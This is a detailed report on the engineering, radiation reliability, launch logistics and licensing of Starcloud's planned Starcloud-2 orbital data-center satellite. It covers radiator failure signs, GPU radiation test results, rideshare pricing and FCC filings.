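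A more serious problem for the first flight is that the computers would overheat quickly if the coolant stopped. Turyshev considers a 25-kilogram computer module that uses 5 kilowatts. Without cooling, it warms by 0.4 degrees a second and uses up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute. Moving the customer's work to another machine takes too long, so the hardware has to cut the power by itself within seconds. Starcloud also strips weight from its computers, which makes them heat up faster. The wax on Starcloud-1 gave the chip some time, and Starcloud could put a little wax next to the cold plates on Starcloud-2 for the same purpose, although it has not announced any.

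Leaks are a well-known weakness of pumped loops. A radiator that unfolds needs hoses or joints that bend, and *Deployable Thermal Radiator*, by a University of Colorado student team (Clarkin, Fleishauer and colleagues), notes that in current satellite radiators all the coolant passes through a single joint. Tiny meteoroids and debris can also puncture the panel, and the risk grows with its area. Turyshev recommends dividing the radiator into sections with valves between them, because a hole in an undivided loop can disable everything the loop cools. For one satellite over five years, the puncture risk is limited because 10 square meters is a small target and metal shielding over the tubes stops the smallest particles. But valves, spare pumps and shielding all add weight, which makes them tempting to leave out of a radiator whose selling point is its low mass.

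The coating will also absorb more sunlight as it ages, because white and mirrored coatings darken under ultraviolet light and pick up vapors from the satellite's own materials. If absorption rose from 9 to 20 percent of sunlight, an 8.3-square-meter radiator at 57°C would shed 6.6 kilowatts instead of 8. Starcloud can avoid most of this loss by turning the panel edge-on to the Sun or making it a few square meters larger.

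Of the objections to orbital computing, Starcloud best answers the one about temperature swings. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) treats heat as a hidden bottleneck, partly because satellites warm and cool with every orbit, which strains joints and seals. In their white paper, Feilden and colleagues reply that a dawn-dusk orbit has almost no such swings, which is true for about nine months of the year. But computers also cause temperature swings, since a chip that finishes a job can fall from full power to near idle in a fraction of a second. *AI Infrastructure in Space* concludes that the software that assigns jobs must also enforce the temperature limits, for example by spreading jobs among chips or slowing chips before they overheat.

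### How a failure would show in the data

Engineers on the ground cannot inspect the radiator, so they have to infer its condition from sensors. Turyshev recommends comparing each reading with the value a computer model of the satellite predicts for the same workload. He also recommends measuring critical quantities, such as coolant flow, in at least two physically different ways. Otherwise a broken sensor and a broken pump may look the same. The table lists the most likely failures and the signs that would distinguish them.

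| Failure | Signs in the data | Effect on the satellite |
|---|---|---|
| A solar wing opens only partly | Current from one wing stays low in full sunlight | Less power from the first day |
| The radiator opens only partly | The latch sensor does not close; coolant returns too warm at a load that should be easy | At half the area, about half the computing power |
| A slow leak | Pressure falls over days or weeks with no matching fall in temperature | Normal work at first, then a sudden loss of flow |
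| A pump stops | Flow drops and the pump's current changes; chips warm within seconds | Shutdown, unless a spare pump starts |
| Poor contact or a blocked channel at one chip | That chip runs hotter than its neighbors at the same load | One slower or lost chip |
| Uneven flow through the radiator | Parts of the panel stay cold while the returning coolant warms | Less cooling than the area should give |
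| The coating darkens | The panel runs slightly warmer each month at the same load | A slow loss of capacity |
| Chips slow themselves down | Clock speed and power fall while work is waiting; temperature stays flat near its limit | Customers' jobs take longer |

A radiator that stuck half open would be the most damaging of the early failures. To shed 8 kilowatts from half its area, a panel designed for 57°C would have to reach about 109°C, which is too hot for the chips behind it. Starcloud would have to run the satellite at about half power for the rest of its life.

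The last row of the table is the easiest to miss. GPUs lower their clock speed at a set temperature to avoid overheating, so a satellite with an undersized radiator could report steady, safe chip temperatures for months while doing much less work than it should. A temperature chart alone from Starcloud would prove very little. A chart that also showed the computers' power draw, the clock speeds and the coolant temperature would be convincing if it covered several weeks at close to full load and some of the eclipse season.

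Outsiders can check some of this without the company's help once the satellite is in orbit. Several firms photograph satellites from other satellites, and a good picture would show whether the panel and both solar wings had opened. Customers can also time the same job every week. If it slows over several months with no change in the software, cooling is one of the first things to suspect.

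## Keeping ordinary chips working in orbit

Radiation is much stronger in orbit than on the ground, and it can make a chip fail even with steady power and good cooling. Radiation-hardened processors are too slow for Starcloud's work, so the company has to learn how ordinary chips fail and design the satellite around their weaknesses. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that this takes about 30 percent of the company's engineering time. The evidence so far suggests that the GPUs will tolerate radiation fairly well and that the drives and power electronics around them are a bigger worry.

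### What radiation does to a chip

Most particles that reach a well-shielded chip in low orbit are fast protons, many of them trapped by the Earth's magnetic field, and cosmic rays, which are atomic nuclei from deep space. They harm the chip in two ways. A single-event effect occurs immediately when one particle leaves a trail of electric charge in the silicon and disturbs the circuit it crosses. Total ionizing dose, measured in rads, builds up over years as charge collects in the chip's insulating layers, until transistors leak current or switch too slowly.

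The result of a single hit depends on where the particle strikes:

- In a memory cell, it can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. Error-correcting memory repairs most of these flips.
- In the circuits that calculate, it can change a number halfway through a job. The chip finishes normally and gives a wrong answer without any warning, which engineers call silent data corruption.
- In a control circuit, it can make the chip or the whole computer hang until something resets it.
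- In some circuits, it can open an unintended path for current, known as a latch-up. The current runs away and can burn out the chip unless the power goes off quickly. *AstroPix* (2025), a paper on a sensor for gamma-ray telescopes, calls this type of event catastrophic.

Silent errors are hard to catch because the wrong numbers usually look normal. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) used more than three million hours of simulator time to study permanent circuit faults in a data-center GPU. Only about 1 percent of the corrupted results were infinities or invalid numbers, which a program can easily detect. More than 60 percent of the bit-flip events changed more than one bit. Tung and most of the other researchers did this work at Nvidia, with access to the chip's design. A particle causes a brief fault rather than a permanent one, so the percentages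 may differ in orbit.

### Starcloud's tests in particle beams

Engineers can test a chip by running it in the beam of a particle accelerator and counting the errors. In spring 2026 Johnston told SpaceNews that Starcloud had run three rounds of proton tests at a cyclotron in Knoxville, Tennessee, and one round with heavy ions (nuclei heavier than a proton) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. He mentioned only two proton rounds to Sequoia Capital, probably because the third came later. Starcloud has not named the Knoxville site. It may be the one advertised in ProNova Solutions' *Radiation Effects Testing*, a commercial beam line that accepts whole circuit boards.

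The two beams reveal different weaknesses. Protons are the most common threat in low orbit and mostly cause flipped bits, wrong results and crashes. Heavy ions are rarer, but they leave a denser trail of charge and are more likely to destroy a component. The National Academies' *Testing at the Speed of Light* (2018), a survey of US test sites, rates proton beams of 10 to 50 MeV (million electronvolts, a measure of particle energy) as "ineffective" for revealing destructive effects. It lists NASA's beam at Brookhaven as suitable for all packaged chips and assemblies, at $6,000 an hour. If Starcloud used that beam, 24 hours of testing would have cost $144,000 at the 2018 price, which may explain why it has done only one round there.

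Johnston said that 24 hours in a beam can simulate five years of radiation. This is plausible, because some proton beams can deliver that dose in minutes. But the test cannot reproduce five years of heat, wear and repeated switching, which also break chips.

Starcloud uses the results to choose its shielding and software, but it has not published them. Johnston has not said which chips the company tested, how many there were or whether any failed. He told Sequoia Capital that a few findings were surprising, but called them "like our core IP". Keeping the data secret makes commercial sense because competitors could use it without paying for beam time. But customers cannot yet use the tests to judge how reliable the satellite's chips will be.

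### Google's published test

The best public evidence comes from Google, which tested its Trillium TPU for Project Suncatcher, a plan for data centers in orbit. A TPU is an AI chip that does much the same work as a data-center GPU. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes placing the TPU and its host server in a 67 MeV proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The researchers ran memory tests, calculation tests and a complete language-model workload, and called theirs the first published radiation results for such a device.

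A chip behind 10 millimeters of aluminum in a sun-synchronous orbit would absorb an estimated 150 rads a year, or 750 in five years. In testing, the chip's memory began to show irregularities after 2,000 rads. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose tested, which one chip received. Gradual radiation damage therefore seems unlikely to end a well-shielded chip's mission.

Single-event effects were more common. The table converts the researchers' results into yearly rates, assuming 150 rads a year and a chip that runs all the time.

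| Event | Average dose per event | Events per year in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent wrong result | 17 rads | 9 per chip |
| Memory error that the chip detects but cannot correct | 44 rads | 3.4 per chip |
| Crash of the AI chip | 5,000 rads | 0.03 per chip, or one in 33 years |
| Crash caused by the host's processor | 450 rads | 0.33 per server |
| Crash caused by the host's memory | 400 rads | 0.38 per server |

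Three B200s with the TPU's error rates would together give one silent wrong result every two weeks. A B200 has nearly six times as much memory as the TPU, so it would probably have more memory errors. If the errors rise in proportion to memory, the three chips would together have about one uncorrectable memory error a week. Ordinary servers like the AWS machine would crash about once every 17 months. These are rough estimates, since a B200 has a different design from the TPU and the radiation dose depends on the orbit.

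A satellite's radiation dose depends on its altitude because the number of trapped protons rises steeply above 500 kilometers. Google's plan assumes an altitude of 650 kilometers, while Starcloud's large constellation would fly at up to 850. If Starcloud-2 received three times the dose that Google assumed, its total would pass 2,000 rads before the end of its fifth year, and the yearly error rates would roughly triple.

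The H100's clean record on Starcloud-1 is weak evidence. At Google's rates, even allowing for the H100's larger memory, we would expect less than one forced restart in 800 hours of work and about one silent error, which nobody would have noticed. Starcloud-1 also encounters fewer cosmic rays than a satellite in a polar orbit would, because it stays within 45 degrees of the equator, where the Earth's magnetic field blocks more of them.

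The biggest gap in Google's test is its limited ability to find particle hits that destroy a chip. Google used only protons, at an energy not far above the range that the National Academies consider ineffective for finding such hits, and the protons lost energy before reaching the chip. Starcloud's heavy-ion test at Brookhaven may therefore be its most valuable, if the chips it tested were similar to those it will fly.

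Google also has four TPUs in orbit, on a prototype satellite built with the satellite company Planet and launched on a shared Falcon 9 flight on October 1, 2026. At the end of October, Beals (2026) announced in *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* that it had sent back its first AI response. According to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026), heat limits the chips to running for 15 minutes at a time. The satellite will therefore collect evidence slowly, as Starcloud-1 does, and Starcloud-2 could still provide the first long record of data-center chips running at full load in orbit.

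### Smaller chips, servers and drives

Most other published tests involve much smaller chips, because few satellites can power a large one. *Proton Testing of nVidia GTX 1050 GPU* (Wyrwas, 2017) describes putting a gaming card in a 200 MeV proton beam at a Boston cancer-therapy center to get a first measure of its weaknesses. *Proton and Heavy Ion SEE Data on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs*, by Cannon, Lee and colleagues, covers proton and heavy-ion tests of two low-power processors. *Space AI* (2025), a survey, cites a radiation-dose test of Nvidia's small Jetson Nano computer, which kept operating but lost some performance.

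NASA has tested the Sakura-II, a modern commercial AI chip from EdgeCortix, with heavy ions. The engineers saw no destructive events, according to Space Daily. That is encouraging, but the Sakura-II is a low-power chip. A B200 has far more circuitry for a particle to hit, and its power electronics have to deliver up to 1,000 watts.

Storage may be the first part of an ordinary server to fail in orbit. In the best-known flight of such servers, Hewlett Packard Enterprise sent two to the International Space Station in 2017 and relied on software instead of special shielding to protect them. The servers worked for more than a year, but nine of their 20 solid-state drives failed. The station flies lower than Starcloud-2 would, and its walls provide some shielding.

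*Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes a 2022 test in which the Aerospace Corporation, a US nonprofit research center, put four models of solid-state drive in a proton beam while small computers kept writing data to them and checking it. The recommended model, from Western Digital, would need a power reset about once every two years at 500 kilometers and would have a 10 percent chance of permanent failure within two years. At that rate, a satellite with four such drives would have a 63 percent chance of losing at least one in five years. These results fit Johnston's concern about the drives on Starcloud-1.

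### Six defenses and their costs

Shielding is the only usual defense that reduces the number of particles reaching the chip. Ten millimeters of aluminum weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, so a closed box of that thickness measuring 60 by 60 by 20 centimeters would weigh about 32 kilograms, or 7 percent of Starcloud-2's planned mass. Cold plates and the satellite's frame could provide part of that thickness. Shielding works well against slow particles, which add much of the dose, but it cannot stop the fastest ones. A 67 MeV proton can pass through about 18 millimeters of aluminum, and many cosmic rays go much farther. Doubling the thickness of the walls would double the box's weight but cut the remaining dose by less than half.

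Error-correcting memory deals with most flipped bits. A common version stores eight extra bits with every 64 bits of data, which takes 12.5 percent more memory cells and lets the memory repair one wrong bit or detect two. Nvidia already builds error correction into its data-center chips, so Starcloud gets this protection without adding any mass. In the H100, it covers the main memory and many of the caches, according to New Space Economy. Error-correcting memory does not protect the arithmetic, and in Google's test most silent errors came from the calculating circuits and the small memories next to them.

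Checkpoints limit the work lost to a crash or an uncorrectable memory error. The computer saves its progress at regular intervals and resumes from the last save after a failure. *Orbital Data Centers: Spacecraft Constraints and Economic Viability* (2026) estimates that each failure erases half an interval of work on average. If Starcloud saved a job every hour and a failure came once a week, it would lose about 30 minutes a week, or 0.3 percent of the time. If each save took 30 seconds, saving would take up another 0.8 percent. Checkpoints matter less for a chatbot, which only has to reload its model and answer the question again.

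They also don't prevent silent errors, because the computer may save a wrong number along with the correct ones. The surest remedy is to run the calculation twice and compare the results, which halves the satellite's output. Running it three times lets the computer accept the answer that two runs agree on, but cuts output to a third. GPUs sometimes add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the last digits, so the software has to keep the order the same or allow small differences. Adding check totals to the large tables of numbers that AI models multiply catches many errors with only a few percent more computation.

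Johnston thinks that most AI work can do without such checks. He argued in the Sequoia Capital interview that a chatbot asked twice for a poem writes two different poems anyway, so a flipped bit rarely affects the quality. He is probably right about answers to short questions. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate the risk at about one error in three million answers, at one answer per second, far below the rate at which language models make mistakes on their own. But the risk for an hour-long radar job would be about one in a thousand, and a customer planning to send a ship or an aircraft based on the result might well pay for a second run.

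Starcloud can test the argument without a radiation beam. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) describes a method that inserts one to eight random faults into language models running on an Nvidia A100, then scores the models on tasks such as math problems and summaries. Starcloud could use this method on its customers' models to find out which ones need checking.

A latch-up requires a much faster response. NIPNE, a Romanian nuclear physics institute, cuts the power in its beam tests as soon as a part warms by more than 15 degrees. A satellite can use sensors that switch off any circuit drawing too much current, and watchdog timers that restart a computer when it stops responding. Turyshev recommends both for commercial processors in orbit. The parts weigh very little, and the main drawback is the work lost in each restart, including restarts from false alarms.

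Current sensors work less well on a large GPU than on a small chip. A B200 at full power draws roughly a thousand amperes at about one volt, and the current swings widely as jobs start and stop, so a few extra amperes in one corner of the chip would not stand out. One volt is often too low to sustain a latch-up, but the power converters run at higher voltages and are probably more at risk. Giving each GPU its own converter and switch would at least keep a short circuit in one from shutting down the others.

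When a part fails permanently, only a spare can restore the lost capacity. Johnston told McKinsey that Starcloud will bypass failed parts rather than repair them. Judging by the weight of Nvidia's eight-GPU board, a spare B200 would add about 4 kilograms, plus its cold plate and pipes. It would use no power while switched off, but it would still absorb radiation. Johnston also said that if a whole satellite fails, its work can move to another one. That will be true of a large constellation, but a single Starcloud-2 would have no backup, and if there were two, losing one would halve the capacity.

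### Surviving the launch

The hardware has to survive the launch before any of these defenses matter. A trip to low orbit takes about ten minutes, with intense vibration and acceleration of up to 10 times the force of gravity (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). At 10 g, a one-kilogram cold plate presses on its mountings as hard as a 10-kilogram plate would on the ground. Vibration can do more damage than steady acceleration, because a circuit board that shakes at its natural frequency flexes much further and can crack the solder under a large chip.

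A data-center GPU is poorly suited to launch. It is wide, heavy and connected to its board by thousands of tiny joints, and its makers expect it to be shipped in padded packaging. Starcloud can remove heavy parts, as it did with the H100, and add screws, stiffeners and glue. These additions increase mass, and glue makes later repairs on the ground harder.

Engineers check the design by bolting the satellite to a machine that shakes it at least as hard as they expect the rocket to. They should run the computers before and after the test, and again while hot and cold, because a cracked solder joint can still conduct until the metal expands or shrinks. The A6000 lost on Starcloud-1 shows that a card can pass every check on the ground and still not work in orbit. A shake test also uses up some of the solder's life, so companies often test one copy harshly and fly another. For Starcloud, that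 would mean buying a second set of expensive chips.

### How much a few chips can prove

If every GPU on Starcloud-2 survives its first year, Starcloud will have good news but very little evidence about the failure rate. Suppose that each chip has a probability p of failing within the year and that the failures are independent. The chance that none of n chips fails is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that would produce such a record 5 percent of the time. For large n, this rate is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. The approximation is too high when n is small, so the table also gives the exact figure.

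| Chips with no failures in a year | Rule of three | Exact 95 percent upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (a likely number of B200s on one satellite) | 100% | 63% |
| 6 (the same on two satellites) | 50% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Three B200s could work perfectly for a year even if the true failure rate were above 50 percent. The A6000 was the only one of five GPUs to fail, which is compatible with any failure rate from less than 1 percent to about 70 percent.

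On the ground, the rate is far lower than these limits. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days, or about 9 times a year for every 100 chips. Some of those chips probably worked again after a reset. Johnston estimates that a 10 percent increase would wipe out the savings on energy. That increase would raise the rate from 9 to 9.9, and detecting it reliably would take about 8,000 chips running for a year.

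Chips on one satellite also provide less evidence than the same number on separate satellites, because their failures are not independent. A bad pump or a solar storm could affect all three at once. The results would also cover only one orbit and one part of the Sun's 11-year cycle.

Frequent errors are much easier to measure than permanent failures. If three GPUs produce 26 silent errors in a year, the number expected from Google's rates, Starcloud could estimate the true rate to within about 40 percent. To find these errors, it would have to run a test job with a known answer repeatedly, or rerun customers' jobs and compare the results. It could count corrected memory errors with almost no extra work. Given each chip's running hours and radiation dose, outsiders could compare these counts with Google's beam test and see whether a B200 in orbit behaves as ground tests predict.

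## Licensing, launch and the slipping date

Starcloud has moved the launch from 2026 into 2027, and none of these measurements can start until the satellite is in orbit. The company does not seem to have publicly explained the delay. As of early December 2026, it had not named a flight or a launch date.

### How the date moved

The table lists Starcloud's stated plans in the order in which they appeared.

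| When | Plan | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | One satellite, fully operational "by 2026" | Starcloud's web page |
| February and March 2026 | One satellite, October 2026 | Company announcements and press reports |
| Mid-March 2026 | One satellite, 2027 | Starcloud's web page, by then updated |
| May 2026 | One satellite on a Falcon 9, January 2027 | Johnston's interview with SpaceNews |
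| August 2026 | Two satellites of 8 kilowatts each, on shared flights in 2027 | Press coverage of the second funding round |

The two March entries give different launch dates, and the one from Starcloud's website proved more accurate. isstracker.pl's *Starcloud files plans for 88,000-satellite constellation*, a reprint of a SpaceNews story, reported on March 16 that the website gave 2027. Two weeks later, coverage of the first funding round, such as Particle.news' *Starcloud Raises $170 Million at $1.1 Billion Valuation for Orbital Data Centers*, still gave October 2026.

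The 2027 date did not come from a government filing. Starcloud's application to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) mentions neither Starcloud-2 nor a launch year. Particle.news' *Nvidia Debuts Space-Ready AI Module as Starcloud Seeks FCC OK* (2026) lists the application and the 2027 target one after the other, which can make them seem connected.

The delay was most likely because the satellite was not ready. In spring 2026 Starcloud had only begun testing a mock-up of the radiator, which left about half a year to build the real one, attach it and test the whole spacecraft. SpaceX launched a shared Falcon 9 with 130 payloads on October 1 (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX’s rideshare launch kicks off milestone mission for Starfish Space’s first Otter*). That was probably the flight Starcloud had in mind in March.

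Starcloud has not withdrawn the January date. Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, wrote in August that the company had booked both satellites on "rideshare flights in 2027", and the first flight could still be in January. The company's press release that day, which Offshore Source reprinted, gave no launch date but described production lines for Starcloud-3 at a new factory in Woodinville, Washington.

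### Getting a place on a shared rocket

A rideshare is a launch on which many customers' satellites share one rocket. SpaceX runs two series of them on Falcon 9: Transporter flights go to sun-synchronous orbits, and Bandwagon flights go to orbits at a lower angle to the equator. A customer can book with SpaceX or with a broker such as Exolaunch or SEOPS, which buys space in bulk and handles much of the installation. The usual steps are these:

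1. The customer reserves a mounting position of a certain size and mass, often two years ahead.
2. Its engineers make the satellite fit the space around that position. Starcloud-2 would have to fold more than 30 square meters of solar array and radiator against its body.
3. They test the satellite and send SpaceX the results. SpaceX wants evidence that no part will break off and that the batteries and fuel tanks are safe, because a failure could wreck the other passengers' satellites. Whether the GPUs survive is the customer's own concern.
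4. The satellite travels to the launch site some weeks before the flight, where technicians fuel it and attach it to the ring that will release it.
5. The rocket releases the satellites in a fixed order. Each one switches itself on, steadies itself and calls the ground by radio.

Starcloud-2 weighs 450 kilograms, which is heavy for a rideshare but within the limits. Exolaunch handles microsatellites of 20 to 800 kilograms as well as larger payloads, according to Space Insider. Two Starcloud-2 satellites would weigh 900 kilograms, nearly as much as the 1,000 kilograms of capacity that the French broker RIDE! Space bought on one future flight for its European customers.

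A rideshare rocket launches without any satellite that isn't ready, and a place on another flight is hard to find. SpaceX's rideshare website listed flights only through the end of 2027 and showed them all as full, according to SpaceNews' *Exolaunch and SEOPS purchase Falcon 9 launches for dedicated rideshare missions*. A satellite that is one month late could therefore be delayed by a year unless another customer drops out or a broker has a spare place.

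### The price of 450 kilograms

SpaceX announced its rideshare program in August 2019 at $2.25 million for a small satellite, a price that New Space Economy (2026) calls almost provocative. It soon cut that price and began charging by the kilogram. The public rate was about $6,500 per kilogram in 2025 and had been rising by roughly $500 a year. If that pattern holds, a 2027 flight costs $7,500 per kilogram, and Starcloud-2 would pay

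450 × $7,500 = $3.4 million.

This is an estimate from list prices, and Starcloud's contract may differ. The release ring, fueling and insurance cost extra, but even without them, launching one Starcloud-2 would cost more than the $3 million Starcloud says it spent designing, building and launching its first satellite. The launch price per kilogram is also 15 times the $500 at which Johnston expects orbital data centers to compete with those on the ground.

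Later flights will probably cost more. Evan Hoyt, the president of SEOPS, said in Payload's *SEOPS Doubles Down on Waymaker Dedicated Rideshare Program* that customers should expect "a more honest, true-to-cost price". Hoyt sells the replacement for SpaceX's cheap flights, so he has a reason to prepare customers for higher prices, but he is also well placed to know them. Starcloud raised $420 million in 2026 and could pay double without much trouble, but finding a place on a flight is harder.

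### An orbit chosen by the flight

After a shared launch, Starcloud-2 can use its thrusters to change its altitude, but it cannot realistically change the time of day at which it crosses the equator. That time determines how much of the year it spends in the Earth's shadow.

If the rocket went to an orbit that crosses the equator at 10 in the morning and Starcloud wanted one that crosses at 6, the satellite would have to turn its orbital plane by 60 degrees, because four hours is a sixth of a day. Its thrusters would have to change its velocity by about 7.5 kilometers per second, which is almost its orbital speed. The satellite could instead wait for the Earth's equatorial bulge to turn the plane, which happens slowly and at a rate that depends on altitude. A satellite 100 kilometers above or below its proper sun-synchronous height drifts by about 0.05 degrees a day relative to the Sun, so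 a turn of 60 degrees would take more than three years. Space tugs, which NASA covers in its guide to launching small spacecraft, would need the same velocity change or the same wait.

Starcloud therefore has to book a rocket that is already going to a dawn-dusk orbit. Exolaunch's contracts with SpaceX include some flights to that orbit, but such flights are a small part of the rideshare market. Outsiders will be able to check the satellite's orbit within days of the launch, because the US Space Force publishes the orbits of most satellites.

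### Which licenses one satellite needs

Starcloud-2 needs fewer permissions than its unusual purpose might suggest, since no US agency licenses computing in space as such.

| Permission | Agency | Does Starcloud-2 need it? | Public status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio license | FCC | Yes | No separate application is known |
| Debris and disposal plan | FCC, as part of the radio license | Yes | Same |
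| Imaging license | National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Only if it carries a sensor that images the Earth | None known |
| Launch license | Federal Aviation Administration | Yes, but SpaceX obtains it | SpaceX already launches Falcon 9 under its own license |

The satellite still needs a radio license, although the FCC does not regulate its laser links. A newly released satellite may be tumbling, and it cannot aim a laser until it steadies itself. A radio works in almost any orientation, so engineers rely on it for first contact and emergencies.

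The FCC has a quicker licensing procedure for small satellites, with a shorter form and lower fees. According to Viventine's *FCC Satellite Licensing*, it covers satellites that weigh up to 180 kilograms including fuel and have a planned life of six years or less. Starcloud-1 was light enough for it, but Starcloud-2 weighs two and a half times the limit and needs an ordinary commercial license.

An ordinary license can take about a year. Reflect Orbital, a startup that wants to reflect sunlight to the ground with mirrors in space, applied for one satellite on July 29, 2025. The FCC accepted the application for review in February 2026 and granted it on July 9, 345 days after it was filed (*Order and Authorization*, 2026). At that pace, a company applying in early December 2026 would get its license in mid-November 2027. Starcloud-2 might be approved faster because the mirror plan was controversial.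 Starcloud could also ask for temporary permission, or fly under a partner's license or a foreign one. A January launch looks unlikely because there is no known application, though Starcloud could already have a license.

Starcloud-2 probably does not need an imaging license for its main job of processing data. A radar company that sends data to the satellite needs a license for its own radar, but the rules do not treat the computer that processes the data as a camera. They also exempt cameras that film only the satellite itself, so Starcloud could record its radiator unfolding. If one of the hosted payloads photographs the Earth, however, its owner will need NOAA's approval before the launch, and a delay in getting it could hold up the whole satellite.

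### The application for 88,000 satellites

Starcloud's best-known filing is separate from Starcloud-2. On February 4, 2026, the company asked the FCC for permission to operate up to 88,000 satellites as one distributed data center. The FCC accepted the application for review on March 13 and took public comments in April. It does not appear to have ruled by early December.

SpaceX applied for its own constellation a few days before Starcloud did and received authorization on November 25, Digital Journal reported. This is good news for Starcloud because the government has shown that it will approve constellations of this kind, but the larger competitor has its permission first.

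A license for the 88,000 satellites might not cover Starcloud-2. The application describes satellites of identical size and mass, and Johnston expects the constellation to consist mainly of the much larger Starcloud-3. Starcloud's technical form, *Satellite Space Station Authorizations*, lists one satellite at 600 kilometers and one at 850 as examples of the constellation's lowest and highest orbits. These are not the two Starcloud-2 satellites planned for 2027.

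Starcloud also asked for exemptions from several rules. The FCC normally requires an operator to launch half its satellites within six years and all of them within nine, and to post a bond that can rise to $5 million. For 88,000 satellites, meeting the first deadline would mean launching 20 a day. In its *Waiver Requests*, Starcloud argues that these rules exist to stop operators from hoarding radio frequencies, whereas it wants only a backup radio channel and would accept interference on it. The argument is reasonable, but without deadlines or a bond, the license would cost Starcloud little to hold and would be weak evidence of how many satellites it will build. The company also told the FCC that it has $13.1 billion in letters of interest from large cloud operators, though such letters usually don't commit anyone to buy.

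### Bringing the satellite down

US rules require a satellite in low orbit to come down within five years of finishing its mission. In its application for 88,000 satellites, Starcloud gives their working life as five years and promises to fit them with triple-redundant propulsion, steer each one into the atmosphere, and build them to burn up completely. The company has not published a disposal plan for Starcloud-2, but it will probably follow the same one.

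To steer down from 600 kilometers, the satellite would have to slow by about 155 meters per second. With simple thrusters that have an exhaust speed of 2.2 kilometers per second, a 450-kilogram satellite would need about 30 kilograms of propellant, or 7 percent of its mass. From 850 kilometers, it would need more than 40 kilograms. Starcloud has to reserve this propellant from the first day and must not spend it on avoiding collisions.

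If the satellite died before it could use its thrusters, only air drag would bring it down, and how long that took would depend on its altitude. Assuming 23 square meters of solar array and 8 of radiator, random tumbling and average solar activity, a dead Starcloud-2 would fall from 500 kilometers in less than a year, from 600 kilometers in about five years, and from 850 kilometers in roughly a century. These estimates are rough because the upper atmosphere expands and contracts with the Sun's 11-year cycle, which can change the times severalfold. They support one of Starcloud's promises, to test each satellite in a low orbit before raising it.

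Large panels help a dead satellite fall, but they also make it a bigger target. The region between 600 and 850 kilometers contains fragments of a Chinese weather satellite that China destroyed in a 2007 weapons test and of two satellites that collided in 2009. A marble-sized fragment could go through a solar wing and leave the satellite working, but it could disable the satellite if it hit the body. One or two more satellites add very little to the overall danger in a region that already has thousands. The Secure World Foundation (2026), which works on the safe use of space, directed its comments at the large applications, calling them "a qualitative shift in the scale" of satellite operations.

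The American Astronomical Society (2026) raised similar concerns about the 88,000 satellites, including radio noise and the number of re-entries. If each satellite lasts five years, keeping that many in service means that about 48 burn up every day. For a single satellite with big panels, brightness is the most relevant concern. In a dawn-dusk orbit, Starcloud-2 would be in sunlight nearly all the time and would pass overhead around sunrise and sunset, when satellites are easiest to see. But its solar wings would face the Sun, which is off to one side of the orbit, so people directly below would see them almost edge-on. The satellite may therefore be fairly dim while it works and flash brightly if it starts to tumble. Starcloud has promised astronomers that it will use established methods to reduce brightness, without saying which.

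### Depending on a competitor for launch

Johnston is not very worried about SpaceX as a competitor. He told SpaceNews that he expects SpaceX to use its orbital data centers mainly for its own work at xAI and for Tesla, while Starcloud would supply power and infrastructure to customers who bring their own computers. He may be right, but SpaceX could still hurt Starcloud by filling its rockets with its own satellites.

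This is already happening to other companies. Starlink's share of Falcon 9 flights rose from 54 percent in 2020 to about 79 percent in 2026, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's satellite ambitions squeeze out rivals reliant on its rockets* (2026). Reuters' sources said SpaceX had told at least seven spacecraft companies that Falcon 9 was full until 2028 or 2029. In July, SatNews' *SpaceX Limits Future Commercial Rideshare Bookings Past 2028 Amid Severe Manifest Saturation* (2026) reported that SpaceX had also stopped selling places on Transporter and Bandwagon flights beyond late 2028. SpaceX has made no official statement about this, according to SpaceQ's *SpaceX’s rideshare freeze*, but the reports are consistent with one another and with SpaceX's plan to retire Falcon 9 once Starship flies regularly, described in Space.com's *Goodbye, Falcon 9*.

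The freeze should not affect the two satellites booked for 2027 if they are ready on time, but it threatens Johnston's plan to "tread water" by launching more satellites of the same type until Starship is available. He has estimated that Starship could carry customers' satellites from the middle or end of 2028. SpaceX hopes to start launching its own orbital data centers as early as that year, so Starcloud would be asking for Starship flights when SpaceX wants them for itself. If Starship is delayed by two years, Starcloud could be left with two small satellites and many large ones it cannot launch.

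Brokers offer a few more places before then. Exolaunch has bought two whole Falcon 9 flights, the first no earlier than late 2027 and the second in 2028. SEOPS plans two for 2028, but has already sold 90 percent of the capacity on the one going to a sun-synchronous orbit. The other would put Starcloud-2 in an orbit that passes through the Earth's shadow on most laps. All four flights use Falcon 9, so Starcloud would still depend on that rocket if it bought from a broker.

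Google has ordered a flight on a different rocket, Blue Origin's New Glenn, for its Suncatcher satellites, as Jewett (2026) reported in November in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*. New Glenn is far too large for one Starcloud-2, but Starcloud-3 could use it. A single 450-kilogram satellite is a better match for Alpha, a small rocket from Firefly Aerospace, which is already due to take Starcloud's computing payload to lunar orbit. Alpha can lift roughly 600 kilograms to a sun-synchronous orbit. Starcloud could choose the orbit and the date, but a whole Alpha costs about $15 million, more than four times the estimated rideshare price.

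## The work the satellite is meant to be paid for

Launching one Starcloud-2 would cost about $3.4 million at list prices, excluding the satellite and its chips. The company expects to earn this back mainly from customers who already have satellites in orbit. The table lists the work that Starcloud and its partners have described, and how firm each commitment looked in early December 2026.

| Work | Named customer | What is public about the commitment |
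|---|---|---|
| Processing radar and other Earth-observation data | None for Starcloud-2 (Capella Space on Starcloud-1) | Johnston says there are signed contracts, but gives no values |
| AI inference for US government agencies | None | Same |
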